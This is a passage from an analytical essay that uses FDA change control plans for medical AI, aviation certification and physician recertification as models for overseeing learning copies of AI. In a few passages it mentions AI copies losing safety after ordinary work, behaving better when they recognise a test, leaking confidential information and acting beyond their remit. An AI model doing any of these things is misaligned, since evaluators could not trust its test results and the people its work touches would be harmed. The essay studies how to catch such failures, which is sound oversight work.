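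The FDA intends to extend change plans beyond devices with AI. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists final guidance on such plans for medical devices generally among the agency's priorities for 2026. The European Commission has proposed adding them to EU device law, and the EU's AI Act already allows them.

### The three parts of a plan

Fibresolve, a device made by the Californian company Imvaria, illustrates the plan. It helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs that is hard to tell from more than 200 related diseases. It analyses a chest CT scan and returns either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". In the test behind its first authorisation, it returned "Suggestive of IPF" for 41% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and "Inconclusive" for 87% of patients without it (its specificity).

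Imvaria wanted to improve version 1 by adding the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can forcibly breathe out). In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Imvaria, describe how the company did this under its plan.

The first part of a plan, the description of modifications, lists each intended change and the performance the changed device should reach. The FDA recommends that the plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also explains how often updates will come, whether software or a person will apply them, and whether every device will receive the same ones. Fibresolve's update made a single change, adding a second neural network that reads the scan together with the three new facts. The device combines the two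 networks' results.

The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will carry out and test each change. It covers data collection, retraining, testing and release. The maker sets the pass marks in advance, keeps the test patients separate from the training patients, and commits to not releasing a change that fails. Fibresolve's protocol required version 2 to meet the same targets as version 1, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. The maker also had to show that neither measure was 10 or more percentage points lower than in version 1.

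In the third part, the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change against the unmodified device, then of all the changes together. The maker also considers how one change might affect another. For Fibresolve, an obvious risk is that a hospital has the scan but not the breathing measurement, which was missing for 29 of the 300 test patients. The device then uses version 1 instead.

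Imvaria tested both versions on the same 300 patients. The results for the 137 with thin-slice scans matter most, because the FDA authorised Fibresolve only for such scans.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 300 patients | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity, all 300 patients | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Sensitivity, 137 thin-slice scans | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Specificity, 137 thin-slice scans | 82.5% | 84.5% |

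The two versions gave different results for only ten of the 300 patients. Version 2 detected the disease in three more people and produced three fewer false positives. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that this improvement could easily be due to chance. But the plan did not require an improvement, and the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity, from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, rules out a loss of 10.

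Ten points is a generous allowance for a device that finds 41% of cases, since a fall to 31% would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it now catches. The reuse of the same 300 patients is a more serious weakness. The hospitals had made those scans between 2005 and 2018. In *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the FDA's summary of its original decision, reviewers doubted that results on them would hold for modern equipment and objected to how the company had chosen its statistical targets. The FDA authorised the device anyway, finding "a small probable benefit", and required a further study on modern scans once the device was on sale.

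Testing both versions on the same patients is a good way to find out whether version 2 does worse than version 1 on those patients. But any doubt about whether they were the right patients for testing version 1 also applies to version 2.

### Version control and new applications

Each plan has a title and version number, which the FDA cites in its letter of authorisation so that it's clear which plan applies to which device. The label should describe the version the user has, including any changes specific to the site. If the maker later applies for a change outside the plan, it summarises the changes already made, which the FDA doesn't intend to review again.

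It is a little unclear when Fibresolve's plan was authorised. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues date it to the device's original authorisation, but the FDA's summary of that decision doesn't mention a plan. The FDA's database also lists "Fibresolve (with PCCP)", short for "predetermined change control plan", which the agency cleared on 7 November 2025. In its clearance letter, the agency confirms that it reviewed the plan.

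The guidance includes hypothetical examples of changes on either side of the line:

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity close to the original | A claim to predict a crisis before it starts |
| Skin lesion software | Phones whose cameras meet set specifications | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
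| Ventilator software | Better settings for one group of patients at particular sites | The same change, tested against a different reference standard |
| Feeding-tube X-ray software | Higher sensitivity and more types of X-ray machine | Detection of a collapsed lung |

In the ventilator example, the maker planned the right change but could not follow its own protocol, which is enough to require a new application. A company that makes the change without one may face seizure of the product or a court injunction. The FDA also expects nearly any revision to the plan itself to need its own application. International regulators largely agree, though RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that some countries may allow minor revisions without a new application.

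The intensive-care monitor is the most relevant example for AI that learns in use. Its maker retrains the model to detect crises more reliably and finds that it can now also predict them, which nobody had planned. The maker must apply again before advertising the new ability, because the plan contains no method for testing it. An AI that learns a profession would pick up unplanned abilities all the time. Under a rule like the FDA's, its developer would have to either keep applying or restrict learning to abilities the developer could foresee. The analysis of European law contains a similar criticism, that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot anticipate the changes they will want.

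### Changes that differ from site to site

The FDA also allows for changes that differ between devices on the market. It calls these changes local or heterogeneous, as opposed to global or homogeneous changes, which are the same on every device. The examples so far could all be global. A local change might adapt a device to a particular clinic or even an individual patient. Local changes are the closest match in regulation to copies of an AI that start out identical and learn from different work.

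A maker that wants local changes has to state in its plan which local conditions would justify them. The plan should also state how often updates will happen, from once a year or less to continuously, and which parts of the label they will affect. The FDA expects that makers may need to monitor local changes differently from global ones, but it does not specify how.

In the worked example, the ventilator software recommends settings, which a clinician then enters. The maker did not originally have enough data on patients with a certain condition, so its plan provides for retraining the model on such patients to suit particular sites. The maker then checks the retrained model's recommendations against patients' outcomes and any harm from inaccurate settings, using pass marks from the protocol. It installs the new model only at those sites, with a label explaining how the model accounts for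 local experience and how common the condition is there.

One authorisation can thus cover many versions that the FDA has never examined, which is what a developer with a thousand learning copies would need. However, the maker retrains the software, rather than the software retraining itself. The maker also tests the result and decides to release it, and the device's purpose stays the same throughout.

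The guidance has little detail on copies that diverge. It sets no minimum number of test patients per site and no limit on how far two sites' versions may differ, and it does not call for the maker to compare them with each other. It does call for comparing each modified device with the original. If every local version must stay within 2 percentage points of the original's sensitivity, patients at every site have the same protection against a bad version, and comparing sites with each other adds less. But two versions can both find 90% of cases and miss different patients. A hospital that moved patients or staff between two sites might learn of the difference only by accident.

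Having too few patients to test on is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a hospital's local version correctly identifies 18 of 20 patients with a disease. The estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 97%, so this test could not detect a substantial loss of sensitivity. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 3 percentage points takes nearly 400 patients with the disease. Fibresolve's whole test set had 83, from two medical centres over 13 years.

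A maker could pool patients from many hospitals to get enough to test a local version. But this measures how well that version works for the average hospital, when it was made for a hospital that isn't average. The maker can reduce the problem by testing on pooled patients who resemble the local ones, but it has to know which similarities matter.

### How many devices have plans

Few makers of AI devices have obtained a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had an authorised plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues,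 2025) found plans for 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%, in 2024 alone. The two results are hard to reconcile, since together they would leave only 15 plans for 2023 and 2025 combined. The teams may have counted devices or plans differently. On either count, most new AI devices still need a new application for any significant change.

Outsiders can't always see what a plan permits. Of the 43 devices, 90% had a public summary that listed the planned changes and 83% had one that described the protocol, but only 72% reported all four elements that Dabek's team looked for. The team considers the low uptake of these plans a missed opportunity and could not identify why more makers don't use them.

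By late 2024, the FDA had authorised no devices that learn continuously without a person releasing each update, according to a statement Healthcare Dive attributes to Jessica Paulsen, a senior digital health official at the agency. The FDA does not appear to have announced one since. The FDA's guidance does not forbid such devices. The agency is willing to consider plans in which software applies updates automatically, and suggests that makers limit how far those updates can go. But it describes this as an evolving area and advises makers to talk to the agency first.

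The FDA's experience therefore comes from occasional updates that people test and release. That experience is useful evidence about how to run a change procedure, but it doesn't show that such a procedure would work for a device that updates itself every day.

### How small losses add up

Suppose a device is approved with a sensitivity of 90%, and each update may be at most 2 points worse than the version before it. Sensitivity could fall to 88% after the first update, 86% after the second, and 80% after the fifth. The device would then miss twice as many patients as the approved version, even though every update was within the limit.

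Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials. A company can win approval for a new drug by showing in a non-inferiority trial that it is not much worse than an existing one. If the next company compares its drug with the new one, and so on, each drug can be slightly worse than the last, until the latest is barely better than no treatment.

With a starting sensitivity of S₀, an allowed loss of d and k updates, comparison with the previous version guarantees only

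sensitivity after k updates ≥ S₀ − k × d

whereas comparison with the original guarantees

sensitivity after k updates ≥ S₀ − d

In the example, comparison with the original would have stopped the second update, because 86% is 4 points below 90%. The device could not fall below 88%, however many updates it received.

These formulas assume that the maker knows each version's true sensitivity, but the maker has to estimate it from a sample of patients. An update passes a non-inferiority test only if the data rule out a loss as large as the limit. With the usual 5% error rate, an update that loses the full 2 points passes only one time in 20, so five such updates in a row are very unlikely to all pass.

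Smaller losses are more dangerous. If the maker tests each update against the version it replaces, using 2,000 patients with the disease, and the two versions disagree on 5% of them, an update that really loses 1 point would pass nearly two times in three. About six of ten such updates would pass, for a total loss of roughly 6 points. If each update were instead compared with the original under the same assumptions, the first would still pass nearly two times in three. Once it was in use, the second would bring the total loss to 2 points and would pass only one time in 20.

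Comparing a new version only with the original device can also miss a large decline. If updates have raised performance from 90% to 96%, a later one could lower it to 89% and still be within 2 points of the original. This is a reason to compare each version with both its predecessor and the original, as the FDA's 2024 guidance recommends. In the agency's intensive-care example, the limit on lost sensitivity applies to the comparison with the original device.

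Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If that earlier device has a change plan, the law requires the maker of the new product to compare it with the version from before any planned changes. The baseline can still change, because once the FDA has cleared a modified device through a new application, later products may use that device for comparison. Each clearance does give the agency a chance to notice a decline.

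### Wrong passes over many tests

Even with a perfect choice of comparison, each test can still be wrong, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of tests. Suppose a maker submits 20 updates, each just bad enough that it ought to fail, and tests each on new patients at the 5% level, so that each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that at least one bad update passes.

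The maker can correct for this by making each test stricter. If it allows an error rate of 0.25% per test instead of 5%, the chance of any wrong pass over 20 tests returns to about 5%. Each test then needs a little over twice as many patients to keep the same 80% chance of passing an update that is as good as the old version. This also works only if the maker knows in advance that there will be 20 updates. For a series with no planned end, it could assign half of a 5% total error allowance to the first test, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on. But by the tenth test, the allowed error would be about 1 in 20,000, and hardly any good update could pass.

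Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, treated approval as an automatic policy that accepts or rejects each proposed update while data keep arriving. Some of the policies they considered were simple rules that a regulator might plausibly adopt but that don't limit errors over time. They also designed two that do. One limits the number of bad approvals, and the other limits both the proportion of approvals that are bad and the proportion of bad versions among the benchmarks used to judge later updates.

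The choice of benchmark affects how long a wrongly passed update can do damage. If the maker compares each update only with the previous version, a bad version that passes becomes the standard for the next one. If the maker compares each update with the original instead, the next version has to meet the original standard, so the error has a good chance of lasting only one cycle.

Both of their policies combine three established methods:

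- Alpha-investing treats the allowed error as a budget. Each test spends some of it and each successful approval earns some back, so a maker with a good record can continue testing without running out.
- Group-sequential testing lets the maker examine the data at several planned points as they accumulate, with stricter thresholds to allow for the repeated looks.
- Gate-keeping puts the comparisons in a fixed order, and an update must pass one before it can attempt the next.

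In simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under the policies without error limits. The two controlled policies limited it and still approved beneficial updates nearly as readily as the others. This is encouraging because it suggests that staying safe over a long series of updates does not require rejecting most of them. By contrast, the stricter rule in the trading experiment, which set no budget for errors over time, missed more good updates.

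But the simulations assumed that the patients and the source of the data stay the same. A hospital's patients change, and so do the requests that a learning copy receives. When the patients change, a fall in measured sensitivity might come from the update or from the new patients, on whom the original device might do no better. The maker can tell these causes apart by testing the original and updated versions on the same current patients. This requires keeping the original in working order and collecting new test cases indefinitely.

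Makers are tempted to reuse old test cases instead, as Imvaria did. If a company tries many candidate algorithms on the same 300 patients and keeps the one that scores best, it will tend to choose one that happens to suit those patients. The tests are then no longer independent, so the 64% calculation doesn't apply. The true error could be lower or higher and is hard to calculate. The FDA asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will avoid fitting their algorithms to it, but lets them choose the method.

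The problem grows with the number of copies. A thousand copies that each changed daily for six months would produce about 180,000 updates. If only 1% of those were unacceptable, a test that wrongly passed 5% of the unacceptable ones would let about 90 into use. A far stricter test would let fewer through, but it would need more test cases each time it was run.

### Watching devices after approval

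Some bad updates will pass any affordable test, so the maker also needs to monitor the device after updates. FDA leaders argued in 2024 that AI needs monitoring where it is used (quoted in Paulsen, 2024, *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*).

The AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports a study of 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024, which found that 60 of them had been involved in 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. If Paulsen was right that the FDA had authorised no adaptive devices by then, none of these devices was learning in use. Testing before release had missed faults even in algorithms that stayed the same, so it would be optimistic to expect tests of each update to do better on algorithms that change.

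The FDA suggests that makers track harm separately for each update, look for groups of patients who do worse after a change, and decide in advance when to return devices to an earlier version. Tracking each update is simple when everyone has the same version. If each hospital has its own version, a rare harm might occur once at each of five hospitals and look like five unrelated accidents. To connect them, the maker would have to know which changes the five versions share.

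Monitoring also takes time, because doctors confirm the diagnosis long after the device gives its result. In the Fibresolve test group, half of the patients waited more than 213 days between their first assessment and a final diagnosis. If Imvaria updated the device every month, it would typically release seven more versions before learning whether the first had been right about a given patient. Monitoring can't give timely warning about a system that changes much faster than its mistakes are discovered, so such a system needs either slower updates or some earlier sign of errors.

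### Why the method needs a measurable outcome

All of this requires a number to track. Sensitivity is a good one because doctors can establish who has a disease without relying on the device. For Fibresolve's test patients, a panel of specialists made the final diagnosis, with surgical tissue samples available in 94.7% of cases. Sensitivity also means the same thing for every version, so a 2-point loss this year can be added to a 2-point loss next year.

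Something similar is possible in parts of AI safety. A developer could require that a copy's attack success rate never rise more than 2 percentage points above that of the checkpoint evaluators tested. This rule would have flagged every web agent that Zhao and colleagues tested after it had done harmless work. The arithmetic of bio-creep and repeated tests applies directly if the list of harmful requests stays the same.

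The medical-device approach carries over less well to safety in general. The patients in a good medical test are a sample of the patients the device will be used on, but a list of harmful requests contains only those that someone thought to write down. A copy could keep its score on the list and start causing harm in some other way. Software that reads CT scans cannot tell a test scan from a real one, whereas a capable AI may behave better when it recognises a test.

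Byrnes worries most about an AI's goals, which have no equivalent of the tissue sample. Nobody can look up what a copy really wants and check an evaluator's verdict against it. Without such a reference, a developer cannot say what a loss of 2 points would mean or identify bad approvals afterwards, so it has no error rate to control and cannot work out how many test cases would be enough. A regulator could still require developers to record every change, restrict what learning may alter and keep the original available for comparison, but it could not calculate how often a bad update would be approved.

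## How aviation certifies designs, individual aircraft and pilots

Before an airliner carries passengers, aviation authorities separately certify its design, the condition of that particular aircraft and the people flying it. They also have decades of experience with individuals that start out alike and then change, which the medical regulators mostly lack.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) divides the job like this:

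| Certificate | What the FAA vouches for | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | A design meets the safety rules that apply to it | Surrender, suspension or revocation |
| Production certificate | A factory's quality system turns out aircraft that match the design | Surrender, suspension or revocation |
| Airworthiness certificate | One aircraft matches its design and is in safe condition | Neglected maintenance, improper alteration or loss of US registration |
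| Pilot certificate and type rating | A person has passed the tests for flying, and for flying a particular type | No expiry date, but the pilot may not use them without recent checks |
| Medical certificate | A pilot is fit to fly | Expiry after six months to five years, depending on age and kind of flying |

The table includes all three things one can certify: a fixed version, an individual for a limited term, and a procedure.

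### One design, many aircraft

A type certificate, such as the one issued for the Boeing 737 in 1967, covers the drawings, specifications and operating limits that define a design. The maker earns it by analyzing the design and testing a few aircraft, much as an AI developer tests one checkpoint.

Besides the type certificate for its design, each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate to fly, so a thousand 737s built under one type certificate need a thousand airworthiness certificates. These have no expiry date either, but under FAA rules they remain effective only while the owner maintains the aircraft as the regulations require. A privately owned light aircraft typically needs an inspection every 12 months, and also every 100 flying hours if it carries people for hire. Airlines follow an approved maintenance programme, with tasks due after a set number of hours, flights or months.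 European law sets a more explicit time limit by also requiring an airworthiness review certificate, which normally lasts a year.

Inspectors count flights as well as months because metal fatigue depends on use. Each flight pressurises the cabin once, so an aircraft that makes eight short hops a day strains its fuselage far more often than one that makes a single ocean crossing. Copies of a learning AI would need a similar measure of use, since a busy copy might change more in a week than an idle one in a year. But engineers understand how pressurisation cracks metal, whereas nobody knows how much drift to expect from a thousand tasks. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, safety fell early and then levelled off, which suggests that equal intervals between checks could be the wrong choice.

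### When one aircraft reveals a fault in many

Inspecting aircraft one by one would be a slow way to deal with a fault that the whole fleet shares, so the FAA issues airworthiness directives, legally binding orders to inspect, repair or limit the use of a type of aircraft or part. It issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and judges that the condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design.

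On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The next day, the FAA barred about 171 aircraft with the same panel from flying until their operators had inspected them. Alaska and United then found loose bolts on other aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to allow a repair and had not put back the four bolts that hold it in place. The design was sound, but this aircraft did not match it, even though it had a valid airworthiness certificate and had been in service for only about two months.

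A directive applies even to aircraft whose owners have altered them. If an alteration makes the required work impossible, the owner has to ask for approval to fix the problem another way. *NPA 2025-02(C)* (2025), a set of proposals from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), likewise recognises that a design change or repair may mean that one approved configuration needs a different remedy. Applying the same rule to copies of an AI that have learned different things would be a sensible default. If one copy were found to have a dangerous fault, the developer would assume that every copy had it and exempt a copy only on evidence that it did not.

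The assumption holds better for aircraft than for AIs that keep learning, because two 737s of the same model remain nearly the same machine after ten years, whereas two copies of an AI may have little in common in the part that failed.

### Pilots learn and forget

Pilots are a closer match to learning copies than aircraft are. A US pilot certificate has no expiry date, and neither does the type rating that a pilot needs for each type of jet or large aircraft. The right to use them depends on recent training, practice and checks. These are the main intervals, with European rules for comparison:

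| Pilot | Requirement | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| US private pilot | Review with an instructor, at least one hour on the ground and one in the air | 24 months |
| US private pilot carrying passengers | Three take-offs and landings | 90 days |
| US airline captain | Proficiency check | 12 months, with a second check or simulator training every 6 months |
| US airline first officer | Proficiency check or simulator training | 12 months |
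| EU private pilot, single-engine piston aircraft | Proficiency check, or recent flying plus training with an instructor | 24 months |
| EU airline pilot | Airline's proficiency check | 6 months |
| EU airline pilot | Check to renew the type rating | 12 months |

Many US airlines use an alternative programme, in which the FAA approves a training cycle based on the airline's own data about its pilots. EU airlines have a similar option.

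The intervals between pilot checks reflect both the stakes and how fast people lose skills. Captains carrying hundreds of passengers fly far more than weekend pilots but are still checked more often. Routine flying gives them little practice in emergencies, and automation does much of the ordinary work.

Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use in routine and unusual situations (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots' ability to read instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight demands, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was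 flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

Sixteen pilots is a small sample, and the study can't show how much skill each had lost without a test of the same pilots years earlier. But it suggests that some skills fade more than others. An examiner who watched only the landing could easily conclude that nothing had changed. Re-assessing a learning AI on a few familiar tasks could mislead in the same way.

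In another simulator study, *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that airlines regularly use in training. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when an emergency came in the usual way, but less appropriately and with wide variation when it came unexpectedly. A familiar check can therefore overstate how well pilots would cope in flight, even if they have no wish to deceive the examiner. A copy of an AI that learned from its own re-assessments could likewise come to perform better in them than in deployment.

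Pilot checks also show little about intentions. In March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 deliberately flew it into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. He had a valid licence and medical certificate, and, according to the French accident investigators, his instructors and examiners had judged his skills to be above standard. Doctors had treated him for mental illness, but his employer did not know he was unfit to fly. Airlines can rely on checks of skill without testing motives closely because such cases are extremely rare among pilots, but nobody has a comparable record showing that deliberate harm is rare among AI systems that learn.

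### The 737 MAX

A type certificate does not expire, but makers can amend it. Boeing added later versions of the 737 to the 1967 certificate, and the FAA approved the first 737 MAX as another amendment in March 2017. A changed aircraft generally has to meet current safety rules, except for parts the change does not affect or where compliance would be impractical or add little safety. The MAX, for example, kept an older style of crew alerts that the rules would not have allowed on a new design.

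The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. At first, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A false reading from a single sensor could trigger this version repeatedly.

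This happened on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Several official inquiries examined how the FAA approved MCAS. In one, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities found that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function, and that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it properly. The team recommended that regulators review every change to an existing design for its effect on the whole aircraft, and set criteria for when an old design can no longer support modern safety standards.

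The NTSB's 2019 safety recommendations concern Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond if MCAS moved the tail when it should not. Boeing had tested this in a simulator, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause the movement. That failure also sets off a confusing series of other warnings. The crews in both accidents faced the warnings and the tail movement together, and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

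The US House transportation committee's final report (2020) is harsher about both Boeing and the FAA. According to the report, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response within four seconds. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and the committee found that some of them knew of problems and did not pass them on. Boeing also wanted to avoid requiring simulator training for pilots who already flew the older 737. The FAA agreed to a short computer-based course, and Boeing kept MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

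The separate certificates therefore did not provide independent protection. Regulators certified the design assuming that pilots would respond in a certain way, and the pilots' training was based on the premise that the new aircraft flew like the old one. Examiners could test every pilot on schedule and still miss the problem, because the checks did not include it.

Comparison with the original design might not have revealed the danger of MCAS, which came from how one change combined with a sensor, a set of alarms and the crew's expectations. Bio-creep in medical devices, by contrast, comes from small losses on a single measure, which a regulator can add up. A learned change in an AI could also become dangerous in combination with other things. For example, a copy that handles a hospital's billing might learn to settle small disputes by itself because staff always approve its suggestions.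 That might be harmless until the hospital also lets it issue refunds.

The FAA's directive after the first crash was also inadequate. In November 2018, the agency ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on responding to the false nose-down movement, but let the MAX keep flying. An internal FAA analysis the next month estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The second crash happened before Boeing had finished the fix. A regulator's power to act on a whole fleet is effective only if the regulator understands the fault and is willing to ground the fleet in time.

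### Learned AI and learning AI

Aviation regulators have so far mostly declined to try certifying AI that keeps learning, although their experience with individual aircraft and pilots that change might seem to suit them to the task.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, approved in July 2024, distinguishes "learned AI", which stops learning before it enters use, from "learning AI", which continues to change in service. The FAA expects to approve learned AI largely through its existing rules for aircraft systems, but it needs new ways to check compliance because engineers normally trace each piece of software back to a requirement, and they can't do this for the weights of a neural network.

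A maker of learned AI may collect data in service, train a better version and install it, but each new version must go through safety assurance before installation. The time this takes limits how often the maker can update the system. A five-hour update cycle like Cursor's would be allowed in principle, but proving a flight system safe in five hours seems infeasible.

For learning AI, the FAA says that "it is not possible to qualify each version" and concludes that safety assurance has to "address the learning itself". It suggests this may require new regulations for active monitoring or "recurrent certification", but does not say how often this certification would happen or what it would test. Methods for learning AI are "a lower priority", and the FAA expected them to remain at an early research stage for more than three years. By contrast, it thought internationally agreed methods for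 the most safety-critical learned AI might be possible in three to five years.

Recurrent certification sounds much like the system for pilots, but one of the roadmap's principles is to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". The FAA gives two reasons. Talking about AI as a colleague obscures the designer's responsibility, and it encourages pilots to expect human kinds of mistakes from a system that fails in other ways. The second reason is a serious objection to copying pilot checks, because examiners choose what to test from long experience of how people go wrong.

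EASA is stricter. "Continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments", the agency told Halldale for *Navigating the Runway*, an article on its proposed AI rules. Learning has to happen offline, and updates have to go through a controlled and documented process. EASA says the restriction applies "at this stage", so the agency may relax it later.

These rules are still a proposal, which EASA published in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not yet responded to the comments in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

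EASA is separately planning for AI with more independence. In June, it released a draft of its latest guidance for comment (EASA, 2026) that extends its coverage to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", in which a person may supervise remotely or not be present at all. A maker can finish reinforcement learning before asking for approval, so covering it isn't necessarily a step towards allowing AI to learn in service. This means that even an AI that flies unsupervised could be unable to learn from its flights.

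The draft covers only AI built for specific jobs. It leaves out artificial general intelligence, which "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified", as quoted in *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's guide to the document. EASA accepts that nobody can check everything a learned system might do, so the maker instead declares the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training and test data represent them, and keeps the system within them. This approach suits a camera that recognises runways, but it is difficult to apply to an AI that learns a profession because, as with a medical change plan, the maker cannot list the new abilities in advance.

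Even fixed systems need monitoring, as locked medical devices do. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) recommends asking how a maker will detect falling performance and changes in the data a system receives. Neither agency yet has a method for a system that also changes itself.

### Copies compared with aircraft and pilots

Maintenance works partly because aircraft of one type deteriorate in similar ways. Mechanics know which joints crack and which parts corrode, so they can list the places to inspect. Much of that knowledge came from accidents. In 1988, a large section of cabin roof tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 that had made 89,680 flights, after small fatigue cracks joined up along a seam. The airline's inspections had missed the cracks, and regulators and manufacturers then introduced new inspections for ageing aircraft. The lesson was useful because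 other old 737s were likely to crack in the same places.

A lesson from one copy of an AI might not apply to the next. A copy could learn a harmful shortcut that depends on the habits of a single office, and an inspector who added it to an inspection list might never see it again. Inspections using the list would still catch common problems, such as the loss of refusals that several experiments found after ordinary work. But a clean result would mean less than it does for an aircraft, because the list would cover a smaller share of what could go wrong.

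Short checks of pilots are informative because pilots share human limits. They tire, forget and misread instruments in ways that psychologists have studied for decades, and a competent pilot rarely becomes incompetent suddenly. But Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent became unsafe after a single refund that received a high rating. An examiner would have no good basis for choosing how often to recheck such agents, whether every six months or every six days.

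Developers have some advantages over airlines. After the second MAX crash, authorities took about three days to ground the aircraft across most of the world, and in the United States it stayed grounded for 20 months. A developer that runs every copy on its own computers could stop them all within minutes and run the original checkpoint in their place while it investigated, though it would lose whatever the copies had learned. It could not stop or replace copies that customers run themselves.

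Copies are also much easier to examine than pilots, because a developer can run as many tests as it likes on disposable duplicates. This would help most with rare failures. If a copy leaks confidential information in one out of 200 situations where it could, a single trial has a 0.5% chance of revealing the problem, while 600 independent trials have about a 95% chance.

Duplicates would also help a developer judge which copies share a fault, as regulators must for every airworthiness directive. Suppose the law firm's copy starts revealing one client's information to another. The developer can give the saved checkpoint the same request. If the checkpoint leaks too, the fault was there from the start and every copy may have it. If it does not, the law firm's copy probably learned the fault later, and the developer can try the request on the other copies. A leak from the hospital billing copy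 would be good evidence of a shared problem. If that copy did not leak, that would be weaker evidence of its safety, because it might have learned to reveal patients' information only when someone asks about a bill.

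## What recertifying physicians has shown

Physicians' skills diverge more over a career than those of airline pilots, who keep flying much the same aircraft by the same procedures. Two internists (specialists who treat adults without surgery) may train at the same hospital and pass the same examination, then spend thirty years in different work, one in intensive care and the other managing diabetes in a small town. Each learns from the patients who come in and forgets much of what those patients never need. American medical boards have re-examined physicians for decades. Because only some had to take part, researchers have been able to study whether re-examination helps.

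### From lifelong certificates to ten-year ones

US doctors need a state licence to practise. Specialty board certification is voluntary in principle, though most hospitals require it. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies more than a quarter of US physicians, used to issue certificates for life. When it later offered voluntary recertification, fewer than 10% of those eligible recertified, according to *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* (2025). ABIM therefore put a ten-year limit on certificates issued from 1990 onwards. Doctors with older certificates kept them for life, which later gave researchers a control group.

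According to ABIM's *Maintenance of Certification at a Glance* (2026), doctors must earn 100 points every five years, mostly from courses and other learning, and meet an assessment requirement. Traditionally, they meet it by taking a long examination at a test centre every ten years. The newer option is the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment, a set of questions each quarter for five years, which doctors may answer "open-book". Cardiologists can also choose an annual assessment.

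ABIM reports that 99% of certificates due for assessment in 2025 met the requirement, 90% of them through the quarterly questions. The 99% figure mostly measures participation, because the quarterly assessment produces a pass or fail result only after five years, and in most specialties it began in 2022. By the end of 2025, doctors using it had kept their certificates by answering enough questions, whether or not they answered them well. Among doctors who took the long examination on schedule, 94% passed. Those who failed had another year to try again and stayed certified in the meantime.

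### The British alternative

The UK's General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses doctors, introduced a different system, called revalidation, in December 2012. It has no standardised test. Under the GMC's *Guidance for doctors*, each doctor has an annual appraisal that covers all of their medical work in the UK. A senior doctor called the responsible officer then recommends, usually every five years, whether the GMC should renew the doctor's licence.

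The appraisal uses evidence from the workplace. The GMC's *Guidance on supporting information for revalidation* lists six kinds: continuing education, quality improvement work, significant events, feedback from patients, feedback from colleagues, and complaints and compliments. Doctors also make statements about their health and honesty.

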